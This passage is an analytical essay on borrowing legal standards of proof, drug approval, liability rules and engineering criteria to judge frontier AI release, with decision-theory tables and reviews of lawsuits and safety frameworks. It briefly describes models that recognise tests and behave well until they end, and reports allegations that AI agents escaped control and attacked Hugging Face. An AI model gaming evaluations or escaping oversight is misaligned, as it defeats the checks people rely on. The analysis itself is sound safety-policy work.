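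Borrowing numerical limits is more rigorous than borrowing the courtroom phrase, because regulators can match each limit to the harm, but the numbers are easy to misread. The paper puts the US limit on deaths from reactor accidents at 0.1 per cent. A footnote explains that this means 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that people face, not a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal accident. Anyone who copies the figure without the footnote will think that nuclear regulation is far laxer than it is. Like Aaronson's 2 per cent, the table of AI limits also gives no time period, so readers can't tell how much risk it allows in total.

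Later proposals have used various standards. California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, at one stage required "reasonable assurance" against critical harms. Legislators weakened this to "reasonable care", but the governor still vetoed the bill. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. A year later, eight states sued OpenAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can "ensure" that the models are aligned with human values, which, read literally, is a stricter standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt because it allows no doubt at all.

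### What the costs of error imply

Harlan cited an article that analysed standards of proof with decision theory, and the basic calculation is short. Let p be the probability that a defendant is guilty, C the cost of convicting an innocent person, and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Then:

expected cost of convicting = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of acquitting = p × A

Convicting has the lower expected cost when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

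p > C ÷ (C + A)

If a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is therefore taken to be ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

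For the release of an AI model, p becomes the probability that the model is safe, C the harm from releasing an unsafe one, and A the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. The ratios for AI in this table are invented:

| Decision | C ÷ A | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Award damages in a dispute over money | 1 | 0.5 |
| Release an agent that handles small refunds | 4 | 0.8 |
| Convict, by Blackstone's ratio | 10 | 0.91 |
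| Release a model that could cause a catastrophe | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

The courtroom standard of proof is stricter than the refund agent needs and far too lax for the last model. If that model is 91 per cent likely to be safe, releasing it has an expected benefit of 0.91 units and an expected harm of about 90,000 units.

The ratio of a million is an assumption, and every tenfold change in it changes the acceptable risk about tenfold. The limits in *Affirmative safety* also imply ratios. A limit of 1 in 100,000, for example, makes sense if the harm is about 100,000 times the benefit. People who expect AI to cure major diseases will put A much higher than people who expect better chatbots. But withholding a model usually delays its benefits rather than destroying them, which makes A smaller and the threshold stricter.

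The formula can also account for reckless rivals. Suppose a rival is so likely to cause the same catastrophe that withholding the model would prevent only a tenth of the expected harm. The ratio falls to 100,000 and the threshold to 0.99999, which is still far higher than a jury needs to convict. The rival would justify a release on weaker evidence only if the careful company's model made a catastrophe less likely overall, which the company would also have to prove.

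Nobody knows how to establish such a high probability for a frontier model. Even millions of test conversations without a failure would put an upper bound only on the failure rate per conversation, not on the probability that the model will ever cause a catastrophe.

### A verdict about the future

Harlan's account of standards of proof begins with a dispute about "some earlier event". The boy either took the $112 or he didn't, and a witness might have seen him. Whether a model is safe, however, depends mostly on what will happen after its release.

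The Supreme Court has considered whether the criminal standard suits predictions of danger. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He did not dispute the state's evidence of his delusions, threats and assaults, but denied that it showed he was likely to be dangerous. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

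The Court disagreed and chose the middle standard. Burger wrote that the criminal standard works because it applies to "specific, knowable facts". He doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, and he feared that requiring such proof would leave many patients without treatment they badly needed.

When nobody can meet a standard, the party with the burden of proof always loses. Texas had the burden in *Addington*, so an unreachable standard would have released almost everyone. The 2023 proposal puts the burden on the developer, so an unreachable standard would keep every model that might be catastrophic off the market. The forum reader who called this a ban was right about its effect on such models, but that alone doesn't refute the proposal. If a catastrophe would be a million times worse than going without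 the model, a ban may be correct while the evidence stays poor.

A criminal trial needs a defined charge. In a larceny case, for example, the prosecutor has to prove each element, such as that the defendant took the money and intended to keep it. The claim that a model is safe has no such elements until somebody lists the harms, users and period it covers. The developer also has to rule out a catastrophe in every future use of the model, whereas the prosecutor has to prove only one theft.

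Jurors have no stake in the verdict, and each side in a trial looks for evidence that the other would leave out. A company that decides for itself whether to release a model acts as defendant, investigator and jury. A regulator could take over the jury's role, and the company could present its proof as a safety case. Clymer and colleagues also propose a second document, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. It would serve as the prosecution's case. Those experts would need access to the model and the company's records, because otherwise they would have to rely on what the company told them.

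Finally, a decision to release a model can be reversible, unlike an acquittal. One reason Burger gave for a lower standard in *Addington* was that doctors and relatives keep watching a patient, so they have many chances to correct a wrongful commitment. A company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if it notices the problem in time. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so publishing the weights should require stronger proof than offering the same model through a website.

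### The gatecrashers at the rodeo

The threshold formula treats a standard of proof as a probability, but courts don't always do so. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission.

It is more likely than not that this spectator didn't pay, since the probability is 501 in 1,000. Yet most people think the organisers should lose. If this evidence were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators in turn and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

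One popular explanation is that the evidence has no connection to the particular spectator, since the head count would be the same whether or not this person had paid. A witness's report of seeing somebody climb the fence does have such a connection. Witnesses are sometimes wrong, but an honest one would probably not have reported this if it hadn't happened.

Some evidence about AI models has the same weakness as the head count. Suppose a company points out that 999 of the last 1,000 models released did no serious harm. That record would be the same even if the next model were dangerous. Tests of the new model are normally better evidence, because a dangerous model would probably fail them. But a model that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over will pass whether or not it is dangerous.

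Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence changes a probability, shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1 per cent, and that safe models always pass the test.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | about 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 990,000 |

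In the first row, passing the test barely changes the regulator's estimate. To get the estimate close to one in a million, the regulator has to know that a dangerous model would pass the test only once in 10,000 attempts.

An AI regulator can be less reluctant than a court to rely on statistics. Part of what seems wrong in the rodeo case is that someone who paid for admission would have to pay again because strangers didn't. A company whose product must wait for more tests has a much weaker complaint. Insurers routinely set prices from group statistics. But a regulator that accepts statistics alone is no longer using the courtroom standard, and it should say what standard it is using instead.

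### A political demand for caution

Few voters would understand a campaign for a threshold of 0.999999, but most have heard of reasonable doubt. The phrase conveys that uncertainty should count against release and that the company has to produce the evidence. It also conveys that, as in a criminal trial, one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Using a standard in this way has some legal support. Burger acknowledged that nobody knew how much the wording affected jurors, but he still thought standards mattered for their symbolic meaning as well as their practical effect. Harlan quoted the legal scholar John Wigmore's remark that nobody has found a way to measure the intensity of a belief, but noted that the choice of standard had plainly made a difference to the boy in New York.

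The phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is riskier as a rule for release decisions. A company could assemble enough evidence to persuade a jury and announce that it had met the standard its critics asked for, while still running a risk thousands of times too high. Campaigners who want a halt to the most capable models would do better to ask for one directly.

### Where companies already have the burden

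Regulatory law offers closer precedents than criminal law, because regulators often decide in advance whether to allow something dangerous. Under a US law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within a set time. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and has had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe.

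A drug company needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. The FDA can approve a cancer drug that sometimes kills patients, but it would reject a headache pill with the same risk. Approval covers a stated use and dose, much like an operating envelope, and the FDA can withdraw it.

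Drug approval is a much better model than a criminal trial for ordinary AI products, but it is less suitable for catastrophic risks. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a clinical trial and none has a particular side effect, the trial shows only that the side effect is rarer than about 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept this partly because the harm falls mainly on people who take the drug, whereas a released model could harm people who never used it.

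Licensing goes further, because the regulator keeps its power after the first decision. A nuclear operator must meet conditions throughout a plant's life, and inspectors can stop work if it doesn't. An AI licence could similarly require a developer to produce new evidence whenever it retrains a model or gives the model new tools.

Section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 reverses the burden of proof on one question in a criminal trial. An employer accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Suppose a roofer falls at a building site with no guard rail. The prosecution must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the employer exposed its workers to a risk. The employer must then show, on the balance of probabilities (the British term for the preponderance standard), that neither a rail nor any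 other precaution was reasonably practicable. This is fair partly because the employer knows best which precautions it considered and what they would have cost.

AI developers also know far more than outsiders about what they could have done, so the same division of labour would make sense for them. But under section 40, a developer could prove that it took every reasonably practicable precaution even if its model remained extremely dangerous. A law based on section 40 would therefore also need an upper limit on risk, above which the developer could not go ahead however careful it had been.

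### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two lawsuits in San Francisco show how the burden of proof works when no such law exists. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the groups want the court to bar any system more capable than the companies' best on the day of the filing, and to stop AI from directing research into more capable AI.

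In effect, the groups are asking for the ban that the forum reader predicted, but they have the burden of proof. Under California's Evidence Code, a party generally has to prove the facts its claim depends on, and a preponderance of the evidence is enough unless another law requires more. The companies therefore win if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. A risk below 50 per cent could still meet the preponderance standard, because the standard applies to the facts the groups have to prove, and one of those could be that a serious risk exists. A court could find it more likely than not that a company's work carries a 25 per cent risk, and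 then decide whether exposing the public to that risk is unfair. In one test for unfair practices, California courts weigh the harm of the conduct against its usefulness, and they would consider the consequences of error at that stage. But Amodei's estimate is weak evidence for the order the groups want, because it concerns the future of AI as a whole and not the risk that any one company's next model would add.

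Hetzscholdt objects that the groups treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it, even though people also use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. Because the burden of proof is on the groups, they have to show that incomplete understanding means a lack of control. If the burden were on the companies, they would have to show that they can control systems they only partly understand.

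California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is a better fit for a court because it is mainly about past events, so logs and witnesses can settle most of the questions it raises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants $2,500 for each proven violation and court orders to stop the alleged practices.

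A lawsuit can also leave the company with the burden of proof. If the eight states prove their case against OpenAI and get the order they want, OpenAI will have to show that its self-improving models are aligned before it can develop them. In September, Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

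### The dispute over strict liability

Some AI safety researchers would leave the burden of proof on the injured person but change what that person has to prove. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every precaution, but the victim still has to prove the harm and its cause. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this can be hard. If a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

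Supporters of strict liability compare advanced AI with dynamite, wild animals, nuclear power and early railways. Critics reply that these analogies are faulty because the dangers of dynamite were familiar and undisputed when courts imposed strict liability for it, whereas experts still disagree about catastrophic risks from AI. They add that dynamite doesn't act autonomously and that AI might benefit many people besides its makers. They also complain that nobody explains which similarities are supposed to matter. Some would prefer to keep the negligence standard but make the developer prove that it took enough care, as airlines must when they contest large claims for injuries on international flights.

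The complaint about similarities has an answer in the law itself. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Two of these factors favour strict liability, because only a few companies build frontier models and it is doubtful whether careful work can remove the danger. The value of AI counts against strict liability. The size of the risk is the most disputed factor, though the attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to call the danger of autonomous cyberattacks speculative. Van der Merwe and colleagues still expect courts to be reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

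For the largest harms, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters less, because a company can't pay more than it has. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer would lose no more from damages of $10 trillion than from damages equal to everything it owns, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

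## What the cases share and where they differ

People distort methods in similar ways when they apply them to AI, even methods as different as a courtroom standard of proof and a formula for failure rates. Some keep a method's name but drop its procedures, or keep a formula without the condition that makes it valid. Others give a number without data to support it, or take a threshold from an institution that AI lacks.

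| Case | Distortion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases: from nuclear plants to frontier models | Name without its procedures | A template with evidence and a claim but no argument between them |
| Probabilistic risk assessment and the numbers put on catastrophe | Number without data | Tegmark's 90 per cent chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat |
| Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards | Formula without its condition | A product of miss rates, with no measurement of how often the layers fail together |
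| The constant failure rate and the half-life of AI agents | Formula without its condition, later corrected | A half-life for agents whose hazard rate had not been shown to be constant |
| Adapting a whole reliability programme to AI systems | None | Failure counts with a measure of exposure and a correction for clustering |
| Operations research: planning for the worst case | None | Worst-case planning for warehouses and power grids |
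| The legal standard of proof: safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Threshold without its institution | A criminal standard with no defined charge, prosecutor or jury |

The labels apply to the examples in the last column, not to whole methods. Wisakanto and colleagues also applied probabilistic risk assessment to AI but did not claim precise probabilities. Multiplying miss rates is the mildest distortion because both papers that borrowed the formula acknowledge that layers can fail together.

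Some distortions are much easier to catch than others. Anyone who reads the safety case template can see that it contains no argument. Only data can show that a condition has failed, so Hamilton needed METR's public results to challenge the constant hazard rate. Tegmark's figure is even harder to check, because the closest data come from games between language models.

A borrowed safety threshold looks complete without the institution that enforced it, so the institution's absence is easy to overlook. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is binding because a regulator sets it and can ground an aircraft that doesn't meet it. A company that adopts the same figure for itself has nobody to enforce it.

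In the two cases without a distortion, the purpose of the work was to adapt the method. In most of the others, somebody borrowed a method to reach a verdict on, for example, whether a model is safe to release. Ord's half-life is an exception, because he was asking whether the formula suited AI agents at all.

### The charge of safety revisionism

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, offer a harsher explanation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety terms and methods with vaguer ones. They say this lowers the standard a system has to meet and speeds its adoption, above all by the military.

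Their best example is Google DeepMind's safety framework, which describes a "robustness target set based on a safety case". In traditional practice, a society or its regulator first decides how much risk to accept, and the safety case then shows that the system stays within that limit. DeepMind's wording reverses this order, which would allow any system to pass, because the target could be set at whatever level the system already meets.

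For contrast, Khlaaf and West give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment such as an emergency shutdown system. Equipment at the lowest level may fail up to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and equipment at the highest level no more than 0.01 per cent. Anthropic's policy provided for an "affirmative case" that a model would not, on its own initiative, try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The policy gave no comparable figure, and Khlaaf and West complain that it didn't explain what would count as undermining or as a catastrophe.

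They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which tests the model but not the organisation around it. They also object to general tests of a model's capabilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type, and there is no test for vehicles in general.

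Khlaaf and West care about this partly because, they argue, AI companies that choose their own thresholds take over a decision that belongs to the public. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. He did recommend a limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, but he based it on risks that people already accepted in daily life.

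These comparisons are good evidence that the terms have changed, but the evidence that the changes sped up adoption is much weaker. Khlaaf and West point to Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. It tested general capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This example fits their account, but it doesn't show that the department would have moved more slowly if AI companies had used the older vocabulary.

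They also quote Vice President J. D. Vance's remark that the future of AI won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". They think people can dismiss safety this way because the word is no longer associated with keeping power stations running. That may be true, but politicians have also complained about safety rules whose meaning was clear.

A wish to speed adoption also does not explain all seven cases. Researchers at a government institute helped write the safety case template that lacks an argument. People who want to slow AI down evidently distort borrowed methods too. Tegmark, who produced the number without data, campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the forum contributor who wanted models to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt was trying to make releases harder.

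### A field trained to look at models

Roel Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, gives a more forgiving explanation in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. He observes that computer scientists and software engineers dominate the development of general-purpose AI, so they approach safety with the concepts and tools of their own disciplines. He calls this understandable and adds that safety norms for new technologies have often taken decades to mature.

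The 2025 edition's glossary illustrates his point. It defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, but doesn't include the people who operate it. It defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Someone who starts from these definitions will try to improve the model or the filter, and may never think of training the operators, changing their instructions or banning a particular use.

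Dobbe gives weather forecasting as an example of what this approach misses. Forecasts are often wrong, but aviation can use them safely because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. An engineer who studied only the forecasting model would see its errors but miss why they rarely hurt anyone.

His explanation fits several of the distortions, because conditions of use usually concern a system's surroundings. A light bulb's rated life depends on the voltage in the house, and the reliability of two pumps depends on whether they share a valve. A researcher who tests safeguards one at a time won't find a cause that disables them all.

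But training in software can't be a complete explanation either. Dobbe relies mainly on Nancy Leveson. In 1986, she and John Knight tested whether separately written programs fail independently, so software researchers had a famous example of checking a condition of use decades before anyone stacked filters around a language model. Dobbe presents his account as a plausible reading of the field's history. He didn't survey AI researchers or trace how any particular term entered the field.

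Dobbe also draws a much stronger conclusion, that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it. This goes too far, because if a small model fails at even the simplest steps of an attack, even with help from skilled testers, its developer can say something useful about that danger before choosing any application. Dobbe's point is harder to dismiss for a capable model, and he advises engineers in many safety-critical settings to build something simpler.

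### When leaving a method behind is right

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini question whether AI safety should be judged by the standards of safety engineering. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever methods it uses.

They argue that defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering adds nothing to their own proposal if it means only that both fields try to prevent harm. If the definition also requires the methods of safety engineering, it excludes work that most people in AI safety regard as central. Their examples include theoretical arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, philosophical work on which values AI should follow, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training.

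Excluding this work could also make AI more dangerous. Funders would reject projects for their methods before asking how much harm they might prevent, and governments would consult engineers but not the other people who understand the problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a company could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring research that doesn't count as engineering. Khlaaf and West fear that companies will hide behind loose definitions of safety, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear they will hide behind a narrow one, and both could happen.

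The argument works for research that never claimed to be safety engineering. A philosopher who asks whether AI systems would seek power isn't writing a safety case and doesn't need to follow the rules for one. But a company that calls its document a safety case relies on the method's reputation, and readers will assume the document contains the usual argument. So departing from the source field's method isn't necessarily an error, as long as the borrower doesn't keep a name that hides the change.

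Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. This is partly true, since a pump doesn't look for ways around the controls that contain it. But Pan and colleagues were able to treat AI agents' escapes from test environments as reliability failures, and they proposed ordinary engineering remedies. Traditional safety engineering does lack a method for predicting what an agent will try next.

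The older industries also disagree among themselves about their methods, which makes it harder to say what counts as a departure from them. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include good outcomes. The standard for medical devices defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Reviewers found serious errors in the Reactor Safety Study, and supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. The two engineering critiques of AI safety also differ on safety cases, since Khlaaf and West defend them while Leveson has doubted their value where risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

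### Company frameworks and international standards

Two Oxford studies compare AI companies' practices with established risk management. The earlier one, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. The frameworks usually didn't define risk or explain their choice of thresholds. Anthropic was among the most open about its reasons, explaining that it had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. But the frameworks generally didn't make clear whether the same level represented the same amount of risk across areas such as biological weapons and automated AI research.

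Ziosi and colleagues also found company practices that were largely missing from the standards, which were mostly written in general terms and before general-purpose AI. Several companies used quick tests for early signs of a dangerous ability, followed by fuller tests if the signs appeared. Some gave the model extra tools during testing, because its future users would have them, or arranged for outsiders to attack its safeguards. These departures look like improvements, as one would expect from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument.

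In February 2026 a larger group published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review of the whole process from planning to mitigation (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). It lists 39 unsolved problems, attributing 12 to poor implementation and 8 to a lack of scientific consensus. It labels the other 19 "misalignment with or challenges to traditional risk management".

That label applies both when a company has left out something the established method requires and when the method itself works poorly for frontier AI. Most of the 19 problems are closer to the second situation. For instance, analysts normally list possible accidents by studying past ones, but the worst AI accidents may have no precedent. Analysts also have no settled way to combine test results, incident reports and usage data into one estimate.

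The clearest omission is in the criteria for accepting a risk. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards once its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a threshold specifies when to act, but not how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill, so nobody can work out how effective the safeguards need to be.

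Many companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could then rise unnoticed. If every company accepts models up to 10 per cent riskier than the last one, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases (1.1^10), even though each release passed. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be at least as safe overall, so the risk can't increase in this way.

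Threat modelling is another term whose meaning has almost reversed. In cybersecurity it means working out who might attack a system and how, but in frontier AI it sometimes means working out how the system might harm others. A security engineer who read that a company had done threat modelling might wrongly conclude that it had checked its defences against intruders.

### Motives and results

Comparing documents can show that a term has changed its meaning or that a threshold lacks a justification, but not why. Khlaaf and West compared published texts without interviews or internal records, and they allow that people may have weakened safety principles "purposely or inadvertently". The 2025 Oxford study notes that companies may have considered uncertainty when setting their thresholds without saying so in public. Direct evidence about motives would have to come from drafts, minutes, emails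 or the people who chose the words, and none of these works contains any. The San Francisco lawsuits brought by four nonprofit groups and by the state of California might produce some, since parties to a civil case can demand each other's documents.

Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to prefer a safety standard that they can already meet. But that isn't evidence that they chose a standard for that reason, especially when a company unfamiliar with the older method would have written the same document.

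There is more evidence about results, but it mostly concerns the methods rather than the harm. The Oxford studies show what the frameworks omit, but not that the omissions have caused any accident. Nobody has compared otherwise similar models released under weak and strong versions of the same method.

When a hospital has to decide whether to rely on a developer's safety document, its engineers can't check an argument that the document leaves out. This is true whether the writers were hiding something or had never seen a complete safety case, so their motive matters less to the hospital than the omission.

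## Criteria for judging a borrowed method

Readers have to decide how much to trust a borrowed method, usually without knowing why the author borrowed it. Philosophers of science have studied the more general question of when a similarity between two things supports a conclusion about one of them.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets, because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as Earth does, and several have moons. The philosopher Mary Hesse analysed such arguments by listing the features of the two things in adjacent columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies her method to Reid's example, comparing Earth with Mars. The features the two planets share form the positive analogy, and the known differences, such as Mars's much thinner air,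 form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of Earth that Mars may or may not have, which for Reid included life.

Hesse also examined how the features in each column, which all belong to one thing, depend on one another. Mars's moons are evidence of life only if having a moon helps a planet support life. Without such a connection, even a long list of similarities is very weak evidence.

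The psychologist Dedre Gentner built her theory of structure mapping around such connections. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. For example, engineers can use water flowing in a pipe to predict the stresses in a twisted beam because equations of the same form govern both. Likewise, the formula for pumps can apply to AI content filters, despite their differences, if the failures of several filters are related in the way the formula assumes.

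Paul Bartha, another philosopher, sets two requirements. In the familiar case, the known similarity must be clearly connected to the feature in question, and no known difference may give a strong reason to doubt that the connection holds in the new case. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, chemically similar to morphine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Morphine also relieves pain, and nothing known about the compound suggested that it wouldn't. The analogy gave Schaumann good reason to test the compound as a painkiller, but it took trials on animals and then people to show that it worked.

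Other research follows ideas as they move between disciplines. Catherine Herfeld and Chiara Lisciandra introduced a collection of such studies in *Knowledge transfer and its contexts* (2019). In *The diffusion of scientific innovations* (2019), Herfeld and Doehne argue that people have to elaborate and translate a new idea before another field can use it. For example, a sociologist who applies an epidemic model to rumours has to decide what counts as recovery, because people who stop repeating a rumour may start again, whereas people who recover from measles are immune.

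These criteria can help a reader find the weak points of a borrowed method, but they can't prove that the method is sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable set of rules for valid analogical inference.

### Six criteria

The six criteria below are original. They draw on this research and the seven cases, and no philosopher or standards body has endorsed them.

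1. Does the argument state the conclusion that the import supports?
2. Does it list the method's conditions of use?
3. Has anyone tested those conditions on AI systems?
4. Is it clear which way the result errs if a condition fails?
5. Do the procedures and institutions that made the method work come with it?
6. Could evidence lead the authors to revise or drop it?

The conclusion comes first because it determines how much the method has to prove. "Several filters stop more attacks than one" needs much less support than "fewer than one attack in a million gets through". To meet this criterion, an author should name the system, the outcome, and the period or number of uses that the claim covers.

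Readers are unlikely to check a condition that nobody has mentioned. The hardest conditions to list are those that experts in the source field no longer notice, such as the assumption that somebody at a plant records every failure. A good way to find these conditions is to ask those experts what would make them distrust the result.

A listed condition may still be false, so the third criterion requires a measurement on the AI system in question, or on one similar enough that the author can defend the comparison. Yang's count of how often two safeguards missed the same action would qualify, at least for those safeguards and actions, but a study of reactor valves would not. Authors who can't make such a measurement can still say that their conclusion depends on an untested assumption.

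An imperfect estimate can still be useful if we know the direction of its error. An engineer who leaves the handrails out of a calculation of a bridge's strength gets a figure that is slightly too low, which doesn't endanger drivers. But leaving out the wind makes the bridge look stronger than it is. An author meets this criterion by saying which failed conditions would make a system look safer than it is and, if possible, by how much.

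A method can also depend on people its written procedure leaves out. A nuclear safety case works partly because an inspector reads it and can refuse permission. A paper that borrows this method should specify who will do the inspector's job for AI and what access and powers they will have, or draw a weaker conclusion. This criterion matters a great deal for a safety threshold but hardly at all for a formula that averages forecasts.

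The last criterion is whether a test could make any difference. Anyone who borrows a method should say in advance what result would count against their argument, as Ord did. A standard of proof is partly a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Evidence can't settle that judgement, but it can show that nobody can meet the standard.

### The criteria applied

The answers in the table apply to one use of each method, and a different use could get very different answers. For instance, the template for cyberattacks lacks an argument, so it would do worse than the safety case in the first row.

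| Use of the method | 1. Conclusion stated | 2. Conditions listed | 3. Tested on AI | 4. Direction of error clear | 5. Procedures and institutions | 6. Open to revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases: Buhl and colleagues' sketch | Yes: it sets objectives and a scope | Yes: it limits how far the model may improve | No: it is a sketch, not a case for a real model | Partly: its allowances for progress lean towards caution | No: no inspector can refuse permission | Yes: it expires when progress uses up the allowances |
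| Probabilistic risk assessment: Tegmark's 90 per cent | Partly: it names a threat but no particular system | Partly: the paper on oversight games lists some | No: models acted out escapes in games | No: real escapes could be easier or harder | No: it has had nothing like the Lewis review | Partly: more realistic experiments could change it |
| Several safeguards: the product in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | Yes: the chance that an attack passes every layer | Yes: it includes a correction for dependence | No: it has no measurements of joint failures | Yes: shared weaknesses make the plain product too optimistic | No: few records show what each layer misses | Yes: joint tests could replace the product |
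| Constant failure rate: Ord's half-life | Yes: success falls exponentially with task length | Yes: the hazard rate is constant | Partly: a rough fit in 2025 and a proper test in 2026 | Yes, since 2026: it makes long tasks look too hard and 99 per cent reliability too easy | Partly: the data are public but don't show when runs failed | Yes: Ord gave up the constant rate |
| Reliability programme: Pan and colleagues on disengagements | Yes: whether each company's rate fell | Yes: known mileage and independent events | Yes: they measured the clustering | Yes: clustering makes chance improvements look real | Partly: companies had to report but chose their own routes | Yes: the correction weakened Waymo's apparent progress |
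| Operations research: Dai and colleagues' factory | Yes: ordering that holds up in bad conditions | Yes: formal constraints and past periods of stress | No: the paper reports no experiments | Partly: it shows the cost of caution but not of unlisted disasters | Yes: monitors, a fallback rule and a named person | Yes: late deliveries would count against it |
| Standard of proof: the 2023 forum proposal | Partly: "safe", with no list of harms | No: it has no equivalent of a defined charge | No: nobody knew what a proof would look like | No: it is too lax if read as 91 per cent, and a ban if read as near certainty | Partly: it has a government reviewer but no prosecutor | Partly: evidence could show that nobody can meet it |

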